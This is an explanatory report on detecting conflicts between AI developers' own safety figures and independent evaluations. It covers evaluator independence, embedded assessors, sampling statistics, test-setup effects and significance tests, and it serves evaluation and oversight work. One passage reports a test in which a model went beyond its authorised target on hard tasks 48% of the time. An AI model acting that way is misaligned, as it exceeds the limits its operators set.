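# Detecting conflict between developers' own safety figures and independent evaluations of AI systems

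## What are developer-reported and independent safety figures, and when do they conflict?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour and publish some of the results. A developer-reported figure is a safety or capability result that a company measured and published about its own model. An independent evaluation is a measurement by a body that did not build the model, such as a government institute, non-profit group, consultancy or university. The two figures for the same model do not always match. The difference may be due to chance, because any test uses a finite number of prompts. The testers may also have measured slightly different things, or somebody may have published a misleading number. Telling these explanations apart requires statistics and knowledge of who ran each test and on what terms.

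### The figures and who produces them

A harmful-answer rate is the share of dangerous requests that a model answers when it should refuse. An attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safeguards that succeed. A dangerous-capability score measures how well a model does at tasks, such as those in hacking or biology, that could help someone cause harm. Testers produce all three in much the same way, by giving the model a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Often no person reads every answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a network of government institutes, describes automatic grading, often by another language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities.

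Developers publish their safety figures mainly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and in risk reports, which present a company's argument about how dangerous its models are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed practice as of December 2025, found that system cards often omit methodological details and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators who contributed. A system card may include outside evaluators' results alongside the company's own, so a figure's presence there does not show that the company measured it.

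Several kinds of organisation evaluate AI systems independently of the developer. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems which developers then fixed. The non-profits include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Accenture, a consulting firm, evaluates for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. University researchers also run tests, as do rival developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have assessed each other's systems. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed social-impact evaluations and found that 20 of the 248 sources published after a model's release came from developers that reported results for both their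 own model and competitors' models. The survey classed developers' results for their own models as first-party and their results for competitors' models as third-party. That is reasonable, though a competitor has its own interest in the results.

An outside review does not necessarily produce its own safety figure. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument in the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, so its review was confirmatory. A reader who wants a figure to compare with the developer's will generally need a robustness assessment.

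### Grades of independence

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent) evaluation, but other papers use these terms differently. An evaluator hired by the developer is a second party in *FLARE-AI*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call it an "external" auditor and keep "third-party" for bodies that the audited organisation did not hire. *AI auditing* (2024) classes an auditor as "internal" if it has any contractual relationship with the audited company. In *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a second-party audit is one that a contractual counterparty performs or commissions, such as a public agency buying the product. The label on an evaluation is therefore a poor guide to its independence. It is more useful to know where the money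 came from, what access the evaluator had, and who controlled publication.

An evaluator's financial ties to a developer can include more than fees. METR takes no payment from AI companies, according to NPR, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, whose tools it promotes to enterprises.

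Evaluators' access to a model includes the time they have to test it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the Astra model before its public release, but SecureBio received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's three tiers for outside evaluators. Evaluators on the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. METR, on the top tier, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

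Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* An independent evaluator must be able to choose its methods and communicate its findings without undue influence, have the means to run and repeat the tests, and be able to keep assessing over time. Taking part in a test is not enough to meet this standard. In a 2025 joint exercise, for example, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Few current evaluators would meet every criterion, so it seems best to treat independence as a matter of degree.

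### Outside evaluators in late 2026

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that test results feed into a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a decision on release. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document whose pledges include working with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. Public confidence in those practices now depends partly on what the external auditors and evaluators find.

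Two programmes soon followed. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company. The engagements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one involving six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one covering the company's internal alignment evaluations (tests for behaviour such as deception). Critics think OpenAI promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers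 worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A team embedded at the developer can test earlier versions and match the developer's conditions more closely, which makes its figures easier to compare with the developer's. But it may also come to rely on the developer's tools and data, and then both sets of figures can contain the same mistakes.

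More than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Most of its conditions concern ownership, payment, editorial control and access. One, directly relevant to conflicting figures, is that companies should allow and encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees.

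### The statistics, with an invented example

In an invented example, a developer sends its new model 1,000 harmful requests and counts 20 harmful answers, a rate of 2%. A government institute sends the same model 500 requests and counts 30 harmful answers, a rate of 6%. Suppose both drew their requests at random from one large pool and used the same safeguards and the same grader. Then both figures have the same target quantity, which is the exact quantity a figure estimates. Here, it is the share of all requests in the pool that would get a harmful answer.

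Neither tester knows that share. Each has a sample, and another random draw would have given a somewhat different count. This variation is sampling error, and the standard error is its typical size. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ unrelated requests it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives 0.44 percentage points for the developer and 1.06 for the institute. A range of two standard errors on either side of a measured rate will contain the true rate in roughly 95% of repeated tests. In the invented example the ranges run from 1.1% to 2.9% and from 3.9% to 8.1%, and they do not overlap.

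A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two true rates were equal. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.44^2 + 1.06^2}$, or about 1.15 points, so a gap of 4 points is about 3.5 standard errors, and the p-value is roughly 0.0005. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the two rates are equal.

Percentage points are an awkward unit for comparing rates of rare events. An increase of 4 points triples the number of harmful answers if the rate starts at 2%, but raises it by only 8% if the rate starts at 50%. Statisticians therefore often convert a rate $p$ to log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The invented rates of 2% and 6% become −3.89 and −2.75, a gap of 1.14, whereas the gap between 50% and 54% is only 0.16. Errors on small rates are also closer to normally distributed on this scale, provided the counts are not tiny.

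An observer can instead use Bayesian statistics to work out what to believe about the true rate, given the data. This requires a likelihood and a prior. The likelihood of a candidate rate is the probability of getting the tester's data if that rate were the true one. If the true rate were 6%, the institute would count exactly 30 harmful answers in 500 with probability 7.5%; if it were 4%, the probability would be 0.8%. The institute's data therefore support 6% over 4% by nearly ten to one. The prior describes what the observer believed about the rate before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior, which describes what the observer should believe afterwards.

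Suppose the observer's prior is a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates, with the same weight as having seen 2 harmful answers in 100 requests. Adding the institute's 30 in 500 gives a posterior centred on 32 in 600, or 5.3%. The prior pulls the estimate slightly below the institute's 6%, and would pull it less if there were more data.

This can be done with more than one source. If a university group in the invented example finds 15 harmful answers to 300 requests, its rate is 5%. A shared model is a single statistical model in which several sources inform the same unknown quantity. The simplest assumes that the developer, the institute and the university group all measured one true rate. Ignoring the prior, it adds up the counts to get a pooled estimate of 65 in 1,800, or 3.6%. That value lies outside both the developer's range and the institute's, which suggests that the assumption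 of one true rate may be wrong. It is also lower than the plain average of the three rates, 4.3%, because the developer ran more than half of the requests, so its low rate carries the most weight.

### Difference, conflict and misreporting

In the invented example, 2% and 6% are different rates, and they would be even if each tester had sent only 50 requests and counted 1 and 3 harmful answers. The example's p-value indicates that sampling error would not easily produce the difference, but it doesn't identify the cause.

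Two safety figures conflict when they differ by more than a shared model allows, so whether a conflict exists depends on the model. If the model assumes that all sources measured exactly the same rate, the developer's and the institute's figures conflict. But real testers rarely use identical prompts and graders, and a more tolerant model lets each source's true rate vary around a common value. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the gap of 1.14 is only about 1.5 standard deviations of the difference between the two sources, and a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seven. Most people would not call that a conflict. Anyone who reports a conflict should therefore state how much variation the model allowed and why, since allowing enough variation can account for any gap.

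To accuse a developer of misreporting is to make a claim about its conduct. In the invented example, it would mean that the developer counted 60 harmful answers and published 20, or that it ran ten sets of prompts and published only the most flattering result. A false figure may not produce a detectable conflict when the outside samples are small, and two honest figures can conflict because one grader was stricter. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing, which distinguishes sharply between error and fraud. They define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest. They judge the upper two levels not yet feasible, even for auditors with deep access to a company's internal records, so comparing two published percentages is unlikely to rule out deception either.

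### Why the direction of a gap matters

A low harmful-answer rate is good news for the company that publishes it. A low dangerous-capability score can be good news too, for a less obvious reason: when a model appears very capable in hacking or biology, its developer may have to add safeguards, such as refusing certain tasks to the general public. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest here, in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early so as to meet a launch date. The incentive on capability is less uniform than on harm, since a company may also want to advertise a model's skill. Still, on both kinds of measure, a developer's figure that lies below the outsiders' is the pattern that self-serving error would leave. (On a refusal rate, where higher is better, the pattern reverses.)

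Independent figures can also be biased, often in the same direction as the developer's. An evaluator with four days may not find the attacks that work or the prompts that bring out a model's full ability, so limited time tends to produce low attack success rates and low capability scores. If the developer reports the higher capability score, the most likely explanation is probably that it had more time and better tools, and its figure deserves more weight. If a rushed independent evaluator reports the higher figure under comparable conditions, lack of time doesn't easily explain the gap, and the developer's test needs a closer look.

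## When do two safety figures measure the same thing?

In one test from a cybersecurity benchmark, a model reads 50 descriptions of cyberattacks and names the hacking group behind each. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) scores the answers of Llama-3.3, an open model from Meta, with both methods in the benchmark's software. Strict scoring credits only the correct group and gives 22 right answers, or 44.0%. Lenient scoring also credits related groups and gives 35, or 70.0%. A reader who saw only the two percentages and applied the statistical test from the invented example would find a gap of 2.7 standard errors and a p-value of about 0.007. Most researchers would call that significant, even though both scores come from the same 50 answers.

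The test's hypothesis is that the two true rates are equal, which nobody should expect when one figure counts only answers that name the right group and the other also counts answers that name a related one. Asking more questions would shrink the p-value further without teaching a reader anything about the model. Agreement can mislead in the same way. If a developer measured 2% with safeguards on and an institute measured 2% with safeguards off, a test would find no difference, even though switching safeguards off should have raised the rate.

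### Target quantity and test setup

A full definition of a target quantity, such as a harmful-answer rate, includes the model version, the pool of requests, the safeguards in place and the grader. The test setup is everything in the test except the model: the prompts, tools, number of attempts, safeguards, grader and scoring rule. Changing the setup usually changes the target quantity, even when the figure's name stays the same.

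Berriche and colleagues write a benchmark score as a chain of functions:

$$S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $P$ turns them into prompts, $I$ runs the model $m$ on those prompts, $E$ extracts and scores the answers, and $A$ combines the results into one number. Two testers who use the same model can still differ in $D$, $P$, $I$, $E$ or $A$.

An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models found that a single choice in the evaluation setup sometimes moved a score by more than 80 percentage points. Most of these extreme cases involved a model that failed to produce an answer in the expected form. Typical effects can be much smaller. Changing the rules for extracting the answer from a model's text moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. A difference in setup could therefore explain a gap between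 two figures, but someone still has to measure how much of the gap it explains.

### Model version and safeguards

A product name can cover several versions of a model. Developers fix problems as they test, so harmful-answer rates tend to fall between an early version and the released one. Capability scores tend to rise with further training, though safety training can lower them if the model begins to refuse test questions. In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic describes trials that used various snapshots of the model to test its help with planning a bioweapon. An outsider testing the released version would not be repeating those trials exactly. For models that run only on a company's servers, Berriche and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model identifier and the time of the run.

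Developers can safeguard a model in two main ways: by training it to refuse, and by adding filters that block dangerous requests or answers. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish testing before these safeguards are applied from testing afterwards. Testing before safeguards estimates what someone could get from the model if the safeguards failed, for instance because an attacker bypassed them or stole the model. Testing with safeguards in place shows how well they work, and should include deliberate attempts to defeat them.

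Switching safeguards off normally raises both harmful-answer rates and dangerous-capability scores. Capability scores rise because a refusal on a hacking task counts as a failure, even if the model has the skill to complete it. Anthropic therefore ran its hacking tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with both the production model and a "helpful-only" version that lacked the usual safeguards. A lower score from an outsider who could test only the public product would not have conflicted with the helpful-only score.

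Bowen and colleagues' case study of four models from 2024 shows why a test of capability cannot replace a test of refusals, or vice versa. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they estimated capability with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The American government's AI Safety Institute (US AISI, 2024) also kept the two measurements apart in its report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which treats the efficacy of safeguards separately from skill at hacking and software development.

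Developers sometimes publish figures without making the test conditions clear. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. The sentence states that condition only for Sol, so readers can't tell whether it also applies to Astra. An outsider who tested Sol with those safeguards on, as ordinary customers use it, could get a rate far below 48% without contradicting OpenAI.

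### Prompts, tools and budgets

Harder or more manipulative requests raise a harmful-answer rate. How a tester picks the requests matters as much as their subject, since requests that have already fooled other models will produce more failures than requests drawn at random from the same pool. On a capability test, harder questions lower the score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 13.3% on the benchmark's public set of games.

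Small changes in a prompt's wording can also raise or lower a score. One benchmark in the cybersecurity audit ends its prompt by telling the model to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. With this prompt, Foundation-Sec, a model specialised in security, returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions and scored 1.0%, while the median for unaffected models was 91.9%. On another benchmark, Berriche and colleagues asked the same questions directly, with worked examples, and with a request to reason step by step. Scores differed between the three versions by a median of 7 points and by as much as 40.

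Some tests also use a second language model as a conversation partner. In Tau2-Bench, which tests how well a model serves customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, the second model plays the customer. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, changed that model and kept the tasks, tools and judge the same. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0 in the retail tests when Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer and 80.7 when Claude Sonnet 5 did, a difference of 23.7 points. Because the same change raised INTELLECT-3's score by only 7.3 points, the order of the two tested models reversed. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of a setup change on one model and subtract it from another model's score.

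More tools, a longer output limit and more steps usually raise capability scores. When Anthropic tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on computer tasks in October 2024, it scored 14.9% with 15 steps and 22% with 50. Its score on operating system tasks fell from 54.2% to 41.7% with the extra steps, but the uncertainty ranges were wide enough for chance to explain the drop.

An output limit that is too low can invalidate a test. A benchmark in the cybersecurity audit allowed five tokens (word fragments) for each answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 refused any request for fewer than 16. The benchmark's software treated the error messages as answers, occasionally found a letter from A to D in them, and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. The same fault could be more dangerous in a test for harmful answers, because a grader would find no harm in an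 error message and the model would appear almost perfectly safe.

A harness is the software that runs a model through a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for Astra, both published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with its "Provider Adapter" harness. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two features together raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

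ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Its standard harness compares different companies' models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter estimates what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. For a dangerous capability, the higher score is usually the relevant one, provided that people who might misuse the model can use those features too. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

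### Attempts and effort

Suppose a tester tries each request $k$ times and counts a failure if any attempt produces a harmful answer. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the rate becomes

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In the invented example, the developer's rate is 2%. Three attempts per request would raise it to $1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9%, which is almost the institute's 6%, so the number of attempts could explain the whole gap. But 5.9% is the upper end, because the attempts may not be independent. If the model always gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests and never to the others, the rate would stay at 2% however many attempts were made.

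Allowing several attempts can have an even larger effect on capability tests. Anthropic's February 2025 system card counts a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a set number of tries, often 30. A model that solves a challenge on 10% of independent attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries. Google DeepMind originally gave a model one attempt at a test of AI research skill and reported a score of about 0.15. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that Google DeepMind later recalculated the score to allow multiple attempts and got about 0.72. Whether several attempts are appropriate depends on the threat. A criminal who can check whether an exploit works can keep trying, but someone following a chemical recipe may not find out which of ten versions is wrong until it is too late.

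Elicitation is the effort a tester spends drawing out a model's full ability, for instance by improving prompts, fixing formatting problems or building better tools. More elicitation raises capability scores and attack success rates. AI Lab Watch, which is critical of the companies' testing, describes a set of hacking tests on which Meta's model scored 5% and other researchers later reached 100% with better elicitation. The model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but the original low score was no evidence of that.

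An older disagreement about RE-Bench shows how hard this element can be to isolate. RE-Bench is METR's set of research-engineering tasks, scored so that 0 matches the starting solution given to the model and 1 matches an expert human's solution. In the February 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.2386 on four of the tasks, which Anthropic had modified. It described the improvement over the previous model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as very mild and within the noise. According to AI Lab Watch, the previous model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's testing and 0.51 in METR's earlier testing on the same subset of tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for that model was therefore about ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models.

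Anthropic had warned that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" because of differences in its internal infrastructure. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that there might have been a good reason. Either explanation could be right, and they overlap, since poor infrastructure can make elicitation worse. A low capability score suits a developer, as described earlier, but Anthropic published the warning alongside its result. Without reruns, nobody can tell how much of the 0.30 is due to the modified tasks, the infrastructure or the elicitation.

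Later RE-Bench results don't settle the matter either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists a score of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6, calculated from METR's records, but that score is a pass rate that counts each run as a success or a failure, so it is on a different scale from 0.21 and 0.51.

### Graders, scoring rules and aggregation

Graders make two kinds of error. If a grader catches a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, a true rate $p$ produces a measured rate of

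$$sp + f(1-p)$$

When harm is rare, wrong flags distort the measured rate most, because nearly all the answers are harmless. If the true rate is 2%, a grader that catches every harmful answer but also flags 4% of the harmless ones will report 5.9%. If the true rate is 6%, a grader that misses two-thirds of the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one will report 2%. A grader with "96% agreement with human experts" in a validation study could therefore still produce the entire gap in the invented example.

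A benchmark's grader can also change while its name stays the same. In February 2026, the owner of Multi-challenge, which tests long conversations, replaced the benchmark's grader and 54 of its questions. Chang and colleagues found a score of 58.29 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in a report by Nvidia, and 45.34 on the owner's revised leaderboard. The revision may explain much of that gap, though the two sources could differ in other ways.

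The scoring rule determines how each graded answer counts. Giving credit for partial answers raises both capability scores and harmful-answer rates. Removing unreadable answers from the total also raises them if those answers would otherwise have counted as failures or as harmless. On one task in the cybersecurity audit, Google's Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's reported score was 100.0%, but counting all the questions gives 0.2%. Similarly, in a safety test, dividing the harmful answers by all requests gives a lower rate than dividing them by the requests that the model did not refuse.

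Finally, the overall result depends on how a tester weights the different categories. Suppose the model in the invented example gives harmful answers to 1% of requests about fraud and 11% of requests about chemistry. Its overall rate is 2% on a set with nine fraud requests for every chemistry request, and 6% on an equal mix. Two testers who found the same rate in each category could still publish the two conflicting headlines.

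*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks that test how well AI systems speed up software. One benchmark penalised failures so heavily that the worst ten of its 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a system's score. When the researchers limited the penalty and recalculated the scores for the same work, six of the eight systems changed rank.

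### Matching two figures in practice

The first step is to list the elements of both figures in a table. The calculation for the invented example was based on the assumption that both figures shared the same pool of requests, safeguards and grader. Suppose a reader now checks both reports and finds the following.

| Element | Developer | Institute | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Final version before release | Version on public sale | Unknown whether identical |
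| Safeguards | On | On | Match |
| Requests | 1,000 at random from the pool | 500 at random from the same pool | Match |
| Tools and token budget | No tools, 2,000 tokens | No tools, budget not stated | Unknown; a larger budget would probably raise the institute's rate |
| Attempts per request | One | Not stated | Unknown; more attempts would raise the institute's rate |
| Elicitation | None | None | Match |
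| Grader | Same language model and instructions | Same language model and instructions | Match |
| Scoring rule | Counts complete instructions only | Also counts partial help | Differs; raises the institute's rate |
| Aggregation | Share of all requests | Share of all requests | Match |

An unknown entry should stay unknown until somebody finds the answer. Real tables will have many of them, partly because developers' reports often leave out details of method. Public benchmarks are little better documented, even with published papers and software. Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone. A reader can still ask how different an unknown element would have to be to explain the gap. Here, three independent attempts per request would explain it. That is an ordinary choice, so there is good reason to write to the institute before accusing anyone.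 If it took 50 attempts to explain the gap, the explanation would be much less plausible.

Next, a tester should rerun one of the original tests without changing anything. If the developer's setup no longer gives about 2%, something missing from the table must affect the result, and any later comparison would start from the wrong baseline. The tester then changes one element at a time to match the other setup, recording how much the result changes each time.

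Changes to the grader, the scoring rule or the aggregation are the easiest to test, because the tester can apply them to stored answers. Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring, and it isolates the effect of the change exactly. They call it re-generation when a change to the prompt, token budget or safeguard requires new answers from the model. New answers vary by chance, so the tester needs enough of them, and preferably several runs, to distinguish the effect of the change from noise.

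The order of the changes can affect the result. Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ in both harness and reasoning effort. The 62.7% score is from the "max" effort setting and the 99.9% score is from "high". ARC Prize also published scores for the other two combinations of harness and reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
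| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |

Changing the harness first adds 35.9 points, and then lowering the effort adds another 1.3. Lowering the effort first subtracts 7.9 points, and then changing the harness adds 45.1. The total is 37.2 points either way, but the harness's share depends on the order because the two effects interact. Extra reasoning helps Astra a good deal when its memory is poor and hardly at all when its memory is good. A tester who can run all the combinations should publish the results for each. Averaging over the two orders is a reasonable summary, and it credits the harness with 40.5 points and the lower effort with −3.3.

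In the invented example, the scoring rule is the obvious place to start because the table shows a difference there and the institute already has the answers. If 12 of its 30 harmful answers gave only partial help, the developer's rule would count only 18 in 500, or 3.6%. That would reduce the gap between the two figures from 4 percentage points to 1.6. Some of the remaining gap might come from the unknown elements, which the testers can check in further reruns, and some from sampling error. Any gap left after those checks might be due to a source bias that nobody has identified, and a shared model can include a term for it.

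## How can the gap between two figures be tested?

Once two figures measure the same quantity with the same test setup, sampling error is the main explanation left to check for a gap between them. A second invented example, with rarer failures than the first, shows how much the choice of statistical test can matter. A developer sends its model 2,000 prompts and finds 10 violations (answers that break its safety rules), a rate of 0.5%. An outside body, evaluator A, sends the same model 600 prompts and finds 12 violations, a rate of 2.0%. Both drew their prompts independently and at random from the same large pool, and both used the same safeguards, grader and scoring rule.

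### Two independent samples

The simplest test, already used on the first invented example, divides the gap by its standard error. In that example, the gap is 1.5 percentage points and its standard error is 0.59 points, so their ratio, the z-score, is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.01. Many textbooks calculate the standard error differently. Because the test assumes the true rates are equal, they combine the samples into one rate, 22 in 2,600, and use it for both parties. The z-score is then 3.5 and the p-value about 0.0004. The two versions differ so much because the standard error of a rare rate depends heavily on the rate itself, and here the smaller sample has the higher rate.

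Log-odds behave better with small rates. If a tester finds $x$ violations in $n$ prompts, the log-odds are $\ln\frac{x}{n-x}$, and their variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

$$\frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{n-x}$$

For the developer, the log-odds are −5.29 with a variance of 0.1005. For evaluator A, they are −3.89 with a variance of 0.0850. The test is

$$z = \frac{-5.29 - (-3.89)}{\sqrt{0.1005 + 0.0850}} = -3.25$$

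and the p-value is about 0.001. The minus sign means only that the developer's rate is the lower one. Converted back from logarithms, the odds of a violation are 4.1 times higher in evaluator A's data, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 9.4. Nearly all of the variance comes from the terms 1/10 and 1/12, so the number of violations determines the precision here, and the thousands of harmless answers add very little.

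Fisher's exact test does not use the normal approximation. It takes the total of 22 violations as given and, if the true rates are equal, every way of distributing them over the 2,600 prompts is equally likely. Evaluator A ran 600 of the prompts, so its expected count is about five violations. The probability that it finds 12 or more is 0.0013. A two-sided test also counts results in the other direction that are at least as improbable as the observed one, but there are none here, so the p-value is still 0.0013. This is close to the p-value from the log-odds, which suggests that the normal approximation was adequate with 10 and 12 events.

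### Zero counts

The log-odds of a zero count are undefined, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but Fisher's test still works. Suppose, in another invented case, that a developer finds no violations in 500 prompts and an evaluator finds 3 in 500. If the true rates were equal, all three violations would come from the same set of prompts about a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25 and there is no conflict at the usual 5% level. Five violations against none would give a p-value of 0.06, so it would take six, with a p-value of 0.03, to show a conflict.

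A common workaround is to add half an event to each count so that the logarithm is defined. With zero events against six, the log-odds test then gives a p-value of 0.08, while Fisher's exact test gives one below 0.05. Almost all of the variance in the log-odds test comes from the added half-event, so Fisher's test is the better choice.

Zero harmful answers in a test is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. After 500 clean prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should shift an observer between two candidate rates. A clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as probable if the true rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it hardly distinguishes between them. Only 458 clean prompts are needed to favour 0.5% over 1% by a likelihood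 ratio of ten to one. A developer that reports zero harmful answers on a few hundred prompts has therefore shown that the rate is not several per cent, and an evaluator who later finds a rate of 0.3% has not contradicted it.

### What a test can miss

A test's power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power).

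In the invented example, suppose the developer's true rate is 0.5% but evaluator A's methods would give a true rate of 1.0%, twice as high. The gap in log-odds is 0.70. With 600 prompts, evaluator A would have only a 27% chance of detecting it. Running more prompts would reduce only evaluator A's part of the variance. Even with infinitely many prompts, the developer's variance of 0.1005 would remain, giving a standard error of 0.32. The gap would then be 2.2 standard errors, and the chance of detecting it about 60%.

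When the developer's data contain only 10 events, no independent sample, however large, can detect a doubling of the rate with 80% power. The smallest true rate that an infinite sample could detect with that power is about 1.2%. For Evaluator A, with its 600 prompts, the smallest is about 1.7%. Detecting a true rate of 1.0% with the same power would require about 4,900 prompts from each party.

Developers have an awkward incentive to run small tests, because outsiders will struggle to contradict the resulting figures. A report of no significant conflict between two figures is of little use unless it also states how large a conflict the comparison could have detected.

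### When both parties use the same prompts

Testers often use a public benchmark, so their samples are not independent. A prompt that draws a violation in one party's run will often draw one in the other's, and both rates rise or fall together with the choice of prompts. The variance of the gap is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

where the covariance measures how far the two results move together. The usual formula leaves out the last term, so its standard error is too large and it can dismiss a real gap as noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, estimate the error for a typical comparison between a model and a version made cheaper to run. If both get about half the questions right and disagree on about 10% of them, the usual standard error is about 2.2 times too large.

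McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, deals with this by looking only at the prompts on which the two results differ. Let $b$ be the number of prompts with a violation in the developer's run only, and $c$ the number with a violation in the evaluator's run only. If the true rates are equal, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of the test finds the probability of a split at least as uneven as $b$ against $c$ in $b+c$ tosses. With larger counts, the statistic

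$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

gives nearly the same answer when compared with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

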